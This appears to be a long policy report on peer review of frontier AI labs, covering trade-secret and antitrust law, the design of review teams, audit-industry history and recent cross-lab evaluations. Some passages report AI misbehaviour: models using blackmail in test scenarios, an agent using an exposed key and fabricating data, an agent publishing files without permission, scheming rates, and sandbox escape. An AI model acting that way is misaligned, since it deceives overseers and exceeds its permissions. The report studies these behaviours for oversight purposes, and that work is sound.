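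The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has nearly the same definition of a trade secret and also permits independent discovery. Under its first article, companies cannot use it to stop employees from applying experience and skills they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. The directive also exempts people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The American exemption is narrower and covers confidential reports of suspected violations of the law to officials or lawyers, as well as sealed court filings.

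### Why memory is the weak point

Suppose an engineer from Lab B spends two weeks at Lab A checking the claim that A's graders never see the model's written reasoning. She reads A's scoring instructions as part of the check, then hands back her notes and goes home. A's servers would probably have a record if she had downloaded the instructions, but there is no record of what she remembers.

Remembering a trade secret instead of copying it is not a legal defence. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal trials in the western United States, explains that facts an employee memorised may be trade secrets, but that her personal skills are not. The two are hard to separate in research. After reading A's instructions, the engineer may remember a particular weighting, which belongs to A. She may also have a better sense of what makes a good grader, which she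 can keep.

Lab B can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it had the idea first. The labs hire from the same pool of people, who read the same papers and work on the same problems. To win, Lab A would have to show that Lab B's version came from the visit. Beck Reed Riden doubts that a plaintiff could trace a particular piece of information through a rival's training pipeline without deep access to its internal systems. Even the people who build large models cannot fully explain how an input affects what the model does.

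Judges have accepted indirect evidence in comparable cases. *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) concerned a self-driving car company whose former chief executive allegedly copied its source code and started a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide hardware chief's last day. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the copied code would need it. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

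This kind of inference would help much less with an algorithmic insight. A competent team might implement a new grader weighting from scratch in two weeks, so finishing quickly would prove little. If the reviewer learned that a method had failed, B would use the secret only by not running that experiment.

The uncertainty is a problem for the lender too. If B was already working on a similar grader when its engineer visited A, B may later have to prove that its team developed the grader independently. Dated research notes would help, as would keeping the engineer away from that team for a while. A careful lender might therefore want its engineer to see as little as possible.

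### Whether a reviewer can be kept off related work

Some US courts have acted before any trade secret was misused. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a former PepsiCo manager, out of a job at Quaker Oats for about five months. Redmond knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, and Quaker wanted him to help run Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete agreement. He had also been less than candid with PepsiCo about leaving, and the judges thought he could not do the new job without drawing on what he knew, an argument lawyers call "inevitable disclosure".

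The inevitable disclosure doctrine fits a seconded reviewer well, since she returns to a direct competitor knowing another lab's plans. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where the courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a lock company's sales executive, a state appeals court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete clause after the fact. Congress took a similar view in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A federal judge cannot use the Act to stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

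California also voids non-compete clauses themselves. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that since January 2024 workers have been able to sue over these clauses, even if they signed in another state, and employers have had to tell affected staff that the clauses are void. This makes it difficult to impose a cooling-off period, during which a reviewer may not do related work for the reviewed lab's competitors. If she promised Lab A not to work on reinforcement learning for anyone for six months, a California court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the promise.

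Lab B can instead promise not to assign her to reward design for six months after the visit. Employers decide what their staff work on, and California's highest court judges restraints between businesses by whether they are reasonable (*Ixchel v. Biogen*, 2020). The clause should limit B's staffing decisions rather than her career, because the 2024 changes made clear that a restraint on a worker can be void even if the worker never signed it. The promise also only protects A while she works for B. If she resigns and joins a third lab the next week, she still owes A a duty of confidence, but there is no cooling-off period.

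English courts, unlike California's, enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its UK staff to non-competes of as much as a year on full pay. A cooling-off period could therefore be easier to enforce against a reviewer from London than one from San Francisco.

A contract between the two companies can also cover some of what trade-secret law leaves out:

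- Lab B itself can promise not to use what the reviewer saw, and can accept liability if she breaks the agreement. Lab A then has a claim against a company that can pay, without first having to prove that the information was a trade secret.
- The agreement can exclude a "residuals clause". These clauses are common in technology deals and allow the recipient to use whatever its staff remember without notes. B might ask for one to avoid lawsuits, but it would permit the very leak that A is worried about.
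- The companies can fix a sum in advance for a proven breach. California courts accept this if the amount was reasonable when they signed, and an estimate of the months of lead at stake would be one way to justify it.
- B can agree to keep a record of the reviewer's assignments and to let an outside auditor see it after a complaint.

All of these make a breach more expensive for Lab B, but only the last item makes one easier to detect.

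### What happened when companies sued

Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, had unusually good evidence when it sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that one of its engineers, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files in December 2015, shortly before he left to found a company that Uber then bought. Computer records pointed to the downloads, and a supplier had accidentally copied Waymo on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's.

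Within three months the judge had barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors in question, and Uber fired him. The trial did not begin until February 2018, and the companies settled within a week for Uber shares worth about $245 million, so Waymo never had to convince a jury that Uber had used its secrets. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one of the files, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, and then received a presidential pardon.

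xAI had a much weaker hand against OpenAI. It sued in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI, and alleged that two of them had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as Courthouse News reported, but it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself did anything wrong. xAI had in fact weakened its own case with an early success. It had obtained an order keeping one of the two, Xuechen Li, from starting at OpenAI, which then withdrew his offer. Since he never worked there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

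xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The revised complaint came down to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly described how xAI had done reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Even if Li had revealed secrets, she held, OpenAI had only received them passively, and acquiring a secret in the legal sense requires some active step.

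On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. The June dismissal stands for now, but an appeals court could revive the claim.

A returning reviewer who mentions another lab's method in a team meeting would be in much the same position as Li. Colleagues who then knowingly used the method would be breaking the law, but the reviewed lab would need some evidence of this before a court let it search the rival's records. The reviewed lab would start from a better position than xAI, though, because the rival would already have employed the reviewer when she saw the secret and would have signed an agreement identifying the material as confidential.

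Three days before xAI's notice, Apple sued OpenAI with the kind of specific allegations xAI had lacked. Apple alleges that a former engineer used a login bug to download dozens of files after he left, and that an OpenAI executive told job candidates to bring actual Apple parts to interviews. These allegations are unproven, but Apple can point to downloads and instructions as evidence, and a leak from memory might leave no evidence of either kind.

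Lawsuits are also slow compared with how quickly an insight loses its value. Waymo's suit took almost a year to settle, and xAI's lasted nine months without getting past the question of whether xAI had a claim. A typical gain in training efficiency gives a lab a lead of only about two months. A judge can order a company to return files or stop using a method, but many courts limit such an order to the length of the head start, which would probably be over before the trial. The DTSA also provides for damages and, if the theft was wilful and malicious, additional damages of up to twice that amount.

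### Antitrust limits on what rivals may exchange

Trade-secret law matters when a lab loses information against its will, but antitrust law applies even if both labs are happy to share. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits and harms of others under the "rule of reason".

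Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless it is part of an agreement to fix prices or output. Judges worry most when there are few competitors and when the information is current, unpublished and specific to one company. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading labs, so a review among them would raise suspicion from the start.

A good motive does not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. A safety review is easier to defend, because labs can look for defects in a model without ceasing to compete. But they could not rely on safety to justify an agreement to delay their releases.

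Sending the information through a third party does not remove the risk either. Arnold & Porter (2026) describe a case in which turkey producers allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats and used it to cut supply. The Department of Justice filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but did not take a side. A review body that passed one lab's plans on to another could face a similar claim.

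Prices, release dates, compute purchases and hiring are therefore topics to keep out of a review as far as possible, though each could come up for a legitimate reason. The alternatives in the last column are illustrations that no enforcer has approved.

| Topic | How it could come up | What the reviewer could record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and costs | A safeguard makes each answer more expensive | Whether the safeguard was running |
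| Release dates | Testing has to finish before launch | Whether the tests were complete, without the planned date |
| Compute purchases | The lab says that it paused a training run | Whether that run stopped, without total capacity or orders |
| Hiring and pay | The monitoring team may be too small | Whether someone covered each shift, without salaries or recruitment plans |

A lab that lends an engineer for a review may fear that the lab under review will hire that engineer. The two labs could agree not to hire each other's staff, but such agreements carry antitrust risk. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies settled with the DOJ over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees, and four of them later paid workers $415 million. A short ban that covers only the visiting reviewers would be easier to defend, but it should be no wider than the review needs.

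Reviewers from rival labs could also use a review to hold up a competitor. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral, 2026) points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model clears it. This is a fair objection to giving these reviewers a vote on a release.

The labs have less official guidance than they had two years ago. The DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and 11 states and the District of Columbia told them not to make exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. The closest model is still the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which treats properly designed sharing of technical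 threat information as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that model vulnerabilities and incident reports are similar to that information, while release timing and training investment carry more antitrust risk.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the labs did not need a waiver to talk about safety, as The Indian Express reported. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the DOJ, offered to meet any lab with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. By 17 November, most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still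 opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Two of them suggested a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter looks like the most practical option for a peer-review scheme with written rules.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act might help too. Joint research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government are judged under the rule of reason and face single instead of triple damages. But the Act does not cover exchanges of price, cost or sales information that the venture doesn't need, and nobody has tested whether a safety review would qualify. A letter or new guidance would not stop a private lawsuit, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

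Under EU competition rules, a company that receives a competitor's sensitive plans even once may have to show that it did not act on them. Passive receipt did not make OpenAI liable to xAI under US trade-secret law, but it would be a poor defence under the EU rules.

### What the law can and cannot do

For a lab deciding whether to admit a competitor's engineer, the practical position is roughly this:

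- The law deters copying code or test sets, because downloads leave records and theft can bring up to ten years in prison. It also gives the lender good reason not to debrief its engineer about the other lab's methods, and both labs good reason not to discuss prices or release dates.
- The law only compensates for a leak that the lab can prove. The money will probably arrive after the lead has gone, and an agreed sum in the contract mainly saves arguing about the amount.
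- The law cannot reach a reviewer who uses what she remembers without telling anyone, or a rival that skips an experiment because she knows it failed. In California it also cannot stop her from resigning and taking the same knowledge to a third lab.

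## Review teams staffed by employees of rival AI labs

A court cannot make a reviewer forget what she read, so a scheme that uses rivals' employees has to control whom the labs send, what those reviewers see and what they work on afterwards. No group of AI labs is known to have tried such a scheme. Much of the design below comes from INPO's practice, and the rest is precautions that power plants needed less.

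### The design, step by step

Suppose five labs, A to E, set up a small review body that builds no models. Every two years or so, about as often as INPO visits a nuclear plant, the body sends each lab a team with one reviewer on loan from each of the other four.

The team leader works permanently for the review body, as at INPO. Visitors request documents from the leader instead of the host, and the leader decides who needs what. This keeps the review away from release dates, chip orders and other subjects that could cause antitrust trouble, and stops visitors from collecting material out of curiosity, but it doesn't protect the documents they need for the review.

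The lending labs send security and evaluation staff, but nobody who trains models. A security engineer who glimpses an unusual architecture may not realise its value and probably couldn't build it herself, but she can still describe it to a colleague who could. Evaluation staff are a harder case, because they could use another lab's elicitation methods in their normal jobs the following week. The rule's drawback is that it excludes the people who know best how a training pipeline goes wrong.

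The host may refuse particular reviewers. Lab A might know that one candidate left it after a dispute, or that another used to work on reward design. Refusals protect only against risks that A can foresee, and A knows little about what work B plans to give its staff next year. An unlimited right of refusal would also let A reject anyone competent enough to find a problem. As one compromise, each lender could offer three candidates, and the host could reject one without giving a reason.

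Before the visit, the host and the review body agree on a short list of claims to check. This narrow scope protects most of the lab's secrets, since a team checking who can access the model's weights has no reason to see the training data mix. It can't protect secrets that the claim itself involves. It also rules out much of what makes an INPO visit useful, because INPO's evaluators find defects by walking through the whole plant.

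OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors, none of them a rival lab, show how strictly a host may want to limit reviewers. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI would presumably give a Google engineer even less access than it gives these neutral organisations.

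During the visit the reviewers work on the host's computers and leave their notes there. The team leader takes away only a draft report, after the host has checked it for secrets. These rules stop reviewers from leaving with code, datasets or the exact wording of a grader's instructions, unless they have memorised them. The rules do not stop reviewers from using residual knowledge, meaning the general ideas and methods they remember from the visit.

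When the reviewer returns to Lab B, the lab keeps her off projects related to the work she inspected and promises not to question her about it. These measures should stop organised debriefing, because several people could later report a manager who ordered it. They cannot stop her from letting something slip over lunch or looking doubtful when a colleague proposes an experiment that she knows has failed elsewhere.

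A cooling-off period keeps reviewers away from training work for a fixed time after a review. Six months would be longer than the two-month lead from a typical insight, but slightly shorter than the lead from a twofold gain in efficiency. The restriction also ends if the reviewer resigns. It would barely affect a security engineer, who never worked on training. If the labs sent people who did, 20 reviewers sitting out six months each would mean losing ten person-years of scarce talent in every cycle.

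Every lab both hosts reviewers and lends them, so a lab that exploits a visit can expect its rivals to shut it out or do the same. This threat deters a lab only if the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss from expulsion is larger than the gain. If a leak is worth two months of lead and the chance of discovery is 5%, expulsion would have to set the offender back by at least 40 months. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, can threaten a plant's insurance, but an AI review body would have no comparable penalty at first. Reciprocity probably deters a lab from systematically debriefing its reviewers, which is hard to hide, but hardly deters a single reviewer from using what they remember. It is also weaker when the labs are unequal, since a lab that is behind learns more from its visits than it gives away as a host.

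### Twenty outsiders per cycle

An exposure is one outsider working inside one competitor for one review. If each of five labs hosts one reviewer from each of the other four, a full cycle creates 5 × 4 = 20 exposures. With *n* labs the total is *n*(*n* − 1), which grows roughly with the square of the number of labs.

It is not known which labs would take part. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reported in September 2026 that the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in its first round. Three labs reviewing one another would make only 6 exposures. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* describes Musk's proposal for rivals to test each other's models, which named five American companies and "three or four" Chinese ones. Musk proposed testing models,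 not sending people, but a visiting scheme with the same members would make 56 to 72 exposures.

Nobody knows how likely a harmful leak is on any one visit. If the chance were 1% and the visits were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 visits would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At 5% per visit, it would be about 64%. For a single host receiving four visits, the chances would be about 4% and 19%. These rates are only illustrations, but a lawyer at one lab and someone looking at the whole industry might judge the same scheme differently because the risk to one host is much lower than the combined risk.

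Labs already lose trade secrets when employees leave for rivals. Each of the eight people whom xAI lost to OpenAI presumably knew far more about xAI than a visitor could learn in two weeks, so twenty supervised visitors in two years might add little to the losses. But a lab's executives would get the blame for a leak through a reviewer, because they can refuse to let visitors in but cannot forbid staff to resign.

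Each lender also gets four people back, one returning from each rival, and together they could outline the methods of the whole field. If a lender sent the same person to all four labs, that person could do so alone. It is better to send four different people and forbid them to compare notes, though only Lab B could check that they obey.

If the five labs lent reviewers in a ring (A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A), there would be five exposures instead of 20, and no two labs would review each other directly, but each team would have only one visitor with recent experience of a rival's systems. A compromise is to keep all four visitors on each team but let only one of them see training material, which leaves 20 exposures to the labs' security practices and five to their methods.

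### What reviewers could take home

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wants the engineers it borrows from member utilities to bring lessons home. A barrier that stops leaks between AI labs also stops this kind of learning, because both happen when a reviewer returns to her employer and does her job differently as a result of what she saw. Labs that want some protection and some learning have to decide which lessons reviewers may take back.

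Labs could share many lessons from incidents without revealing trade secrets. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes two incidents that OpenAI itself disclosed. One of its agents found an exposed access key during training, used it to look for historical data, and made the data up when the search failed. Another put files on the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. Any lab that runs agents can check for both faults, and neither incident reveals how OpenAI trains its models.

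The table sorts some plausible lessons by the same standard. The judgements are this design's own and would need testing case by case.

| Lesson | Could it pass to rivals? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the authority to stop a run, and how quickly they did it | Yes | It concerns the organisation and not the model |
| How an agent got out of its sandbox | Yes, once the host has closed the gap | Attackers could use it before then |
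| How the lab limits access to its weights | In outline | Rivals gain little, but the details would help a thief |
| A software fault that showed graders the model's reasoning | Yes, in general terms | Other labs may have the same fault |
| A kind of practice task that taught the model to cheat | Partly | The warning also reveals what the lab is training |
| The scoring instructions that cured the cheating | No | They are part of the training method |
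| A change of architecture that kept the reasoning readable | Only if the host chooses to publish it | It may also reveal how the lab gains efficiency |

The last two rows are the most awkward because the fix for a safety problem can itself be a valuable training method. The host then has the most reason to withhold the lesson that other labs need most.

The team leader could write down the lessons that may be shared, the host could clear the text, and the review body could send it to all members on the same day, much as INPO circulates reports on accidents. No lender would then gain a private advantage from having an employee on the team. But a written notice is a poor substitute for watching a good team handle an alarm, and this practical knowledge is the main reason for borrowing engineers. If the engineers may not take that knowledge home, the lender gets much less in return for giving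 up its best security people for a few weeks.

### Rivals who are too harsh or too kind

A reviewer's employer has an interest in the result. Lab B might gain customers if its engineer found a serious fault in Lab A's model, or gain time if the finding delayed A's release. Musk is counting on this motive. He told the All-In Summit in September 2026 that competitors would be far more likely to find problems than a lab reviewing its own work, though he admitted the method might not be perfect.

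The opposite bias, leniency, is at least as likely. B's reviewer knows that A will send somebody to B next year, and both companies would prefer an uneventful review. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, also points out that a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning leaves a record, usable in future lawsuits, that it knew of the risk. Musk said that the liability "would be enormous". This liability makes a warning effective, but it also gives the host a strong reason to ask for softer wording, and the lender a reason to agree if it expects to need the same favour.

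American accounting is a long-running example of a few large competitors reviewing each other. In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the profession's national institute set up a section for firms that audited publicly traded companies. Members had to have their quality controls reviewed every three years, and the largest firms usually hired one another to do it. The profession paid for a Public Oversight Board to monitor the programme.

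Confidentiality was a problem here too, because the reviewers read the files of their competitors' clients. The profession's code of conduct let them do so without the clients' consent but forbade them to use what they learned to their own advantage. That ban is close to the promise Lab B would make. Audit methods were fairly standard, though, and the secrets in the files mostly belonged to the clients.

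The reviews seldom found serious fault in the largest accounting firms. When the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, critics noted that none of these firms had ever failed a review by another. In January 2002, a few months before its own collapse, Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche had reviewed its quality controls and given them a clean opinion. A firm could also ask its reviewers to leave out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which were often the ones most worth examining.

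A review of quality controls samples only some of a firm's audits, so it can miss one disastrous client without being lenient. A clearer failure had come two years earlier. In January 2000, a consultant appointed after an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, reported that nearly half of the partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had admitted breaking rules on auditors' independence, for instance by holding investments in clients. Peer reviewers were supposed to check how firms enforced such rules, but the scale of the problem became clear only after the regulator stepped in.

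Peer review worked better among smaller firms. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox, in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost clients after a critical one, which suggests that the reviews gave clients new information. Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel, in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (2009), used an insurer's records on small firms and found that those in which reviewers had noted more weaknesses were more likely to face claims over failed audits. A small firm's reviewer could be blunt because that firm would probably never review her. But each of the five largest firms had only four possible reviewers of similar size, as does each of the five labs in this design.

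In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, Congress replaced peer review among auditors of listed companies with inspections by a new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), permanent managers decide the findings. An AI review body should do the same, arrange reviews in a ring so that no two labs review each other, and give seconded reviewers no vote on the grade or on a release. It could also measure leniency by having a team of permanent staff repeat a few reviews each cycle. If the permanent staff kept finding more problems, the labs and the public would know how much to discount the other reviews.

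### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. This was the closest thing to peer review among frontier labs, but neither lab sent staff to the other. They ran the tests through each other's public APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Each lab also switched off some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

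For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with two Claude models for comparison. In their largest test, one Claude model simulated the users and their surroundings in thousands of conversations, and another scored the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for drug recipes or advice on planning attacks, sometimes after a single direct request. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better in most tests. In separate scenarios designed to tempt a model into harmful acts, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The team had altered those scenarios and did not compare the rates with Claude's.

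OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and so made fewer things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, meaning covert deception or sabotage.

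Neither report reads like an attack on a competitor, since each company criticised the other's models but also reported tests in which they did better than its own. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which was sensible but would have given each a chance to ask for gentler wording. The tests themselves were a clearer source of bias. Anthropic had built its test software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made obvious mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the transcripts. OpenAI's conflict test used prompts developed by attacking particular models, so it might have missed weaknesses in another company's models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. A visiting reviewer who knows her own lab's systems best could introduce the same kind of bias.

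Anthropic could not test GPT-5, which was not yet available, or run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read Opus 4's written reasoning and printed passages of it in its report. Neither company saw the other's training data, code, logs or security arrangements. The access fell short of even the lowest level that Charnock and colleagues propose, because it covered only released models.

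OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall and wanted more standard tools for next time. Bowman and colleagues thought the exercise had exposed blind spots in their methods but had taken a lot of organising, and they expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would scale better.

Even this limited access caused a dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models on 29 July 2025, after the joint tests and before the reports came out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, citing Wired. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its coding tool, Claude Code, before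 the launch of GPT-5. According to American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models at coding, writing and safety, and called this standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

The two companies had usage records to draw on when they argued about where a safety test ends and product research begins. There would be no such records in a dispute over what a visiting reviewer remembered. The joint work continued despite the argument, and the reports came out four weeks later, on schedule or close to it.

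### Attempts to repeat it in 2026

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had worked on a second round of tests, again on modest terms. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. A Chinese summary of the same report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the deal would have been legally binding and left out unreleased models, and that the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year.

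Accounts differ on what became of the deal. Rai and Mint described ongoing talks. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of the coverage, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version better, but his is the weaker source. None of these reports describes a signed agreement.

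Ehsan suggests distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, as a further obstacle. A tester who can put many questions to a rival's model could collect the answers needed for this. The promise not to keep data appears to be a response to this risk, but it is easier to make about transcripts than about what testers remember. La Tercera reported that no competitor had accepted Musk's broader proposal when he made it in September.

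Labs have given much more access to organisations that don't compete with them. OpenAI's four outside assessors can get unfinished versions of models if their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and one of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. No lab is known to have offered a rival anything similar. The labs may be too cautious, but they seem to see a large difference between a neutral reviewer and a competitor's employee.

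### Checking the grader claim with rivals in the room

Suppose Lab A makes the grader claim and the review body sends a team to check it. If the four visitors read the training configuration, grader code and logs, four rivals will know A's scoring instructions and which skills it is training. Choosing security and evaluation staff as reviewers would protect A, but they would be less effective at this check because they would be slower to spot the unusual routes by which reasoning gets through.

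A better division gives the sensitive reading to the review body's permanent staff. The visitors would contribute in three ways:

1. Before the visit, each lender writes down the ways in which its own graders have received reasoning by accident, or could have. The leader merges the lists into one checklist without saying which lab supplied what. The lenders give away a little about their own mistakes, but a useful checklist need not describe any method.
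2. A visitor from an evaluation team designs the sample. She needs to know how many environments there are and how often each one ran, but not what they contain, so A can give her numbers instead of names.
3. The security reviewers check that the logs are complete, that nobody could have edited them and that an alarm goes off if reasoning reaches a grader. This is ordinary security work, and most of what they learn could go home with them.

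The permanent staff then read the sampled inputs and tell the visitors only how many contained reasoning. The visitors never see the scoring instructions, and a hostile reviewer can't exaggerate a finding she did not make. She can still learn the number of environments and how A divides its runs among them, which a rival would like to know.

However, the visitors could send their checklist instead of bringing it, and a permanent employee could design the sample. Only the security work clearly benefits from having a rival's engineer on site, because she can compare A's alarms and logs with those of a system she ran last month. The result on the grader claim depends mostly on whether the review body can hire people who understand reinforcement learning and do not work for a competitor.

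## Permanent neutral reviewers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside the labs, according to the French technology site Clubic. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators would be neutral reviewers, meaning that their employer does not develop frontier models.

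Neutral reviewers remove the largest worry about seconded ones. They work for an organisation that has no model to improve, so nobody there gains by asking them how a lab designs its graders. The new worry is that an organisation that reviews several labs accumulates secrets from all of them, and a thief, a careless colleague or a tempting job offer could expose them all at once.

By a rough calculation, a neutral body can tolerate a much higher chance of a breach if it keeps the labs' secrets apart. In the five-lab scheme with rivals' employees, 20 visits with a 1% chance of a leak each produce an average of 0.2 leaks per cycle. If a neutral body replaces those visitors and keeps everything it learns in one place, a single breach exposes all five labs, so the body does better only if the chance of a breach is below 4% per cycle. If a breach could expose only one lab, the body would do better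 at any chance below 20%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the fivefold difference doesn't depend on it.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

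The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged material (such as exchanges with lawyers) or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally share details after an internal approval when the question is important enough. Withholding the architecture makes sense because an engineer can often repeat an architectural idea in a sentence. But it can hinder a review of whether a new design has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because the evaluators then need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

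The METR team still learns a lot that a rival would want to know. In November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI systems speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", but the evaluators still remember what they read.

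Binding agreements cover the embedded team, and a barrier hides its work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Without a barrier, a researcher could hear about Anthropic's training from a colleague and test an OpenAI model the same day. The drawback is that the six team members cannot freely ask METR's other specialists for help.

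Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is alone in the highest.

| Tier | What the evaluators get | Who was in it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | Nobody named |
| 3 | Access close to an employee's | METR |

Evaluators in tier 1 also need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

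New partners start with limited access while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep a secret and have the skills and resources for the work. This is a sensible start but a weak test of discretion. Anthropic might notice if a partner leaked a document, but probably not if someone passed on an idea from memory. A clean record in tier 1 is therefore little evidence about the main risk in tier 3.

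### Who pays the evaluators

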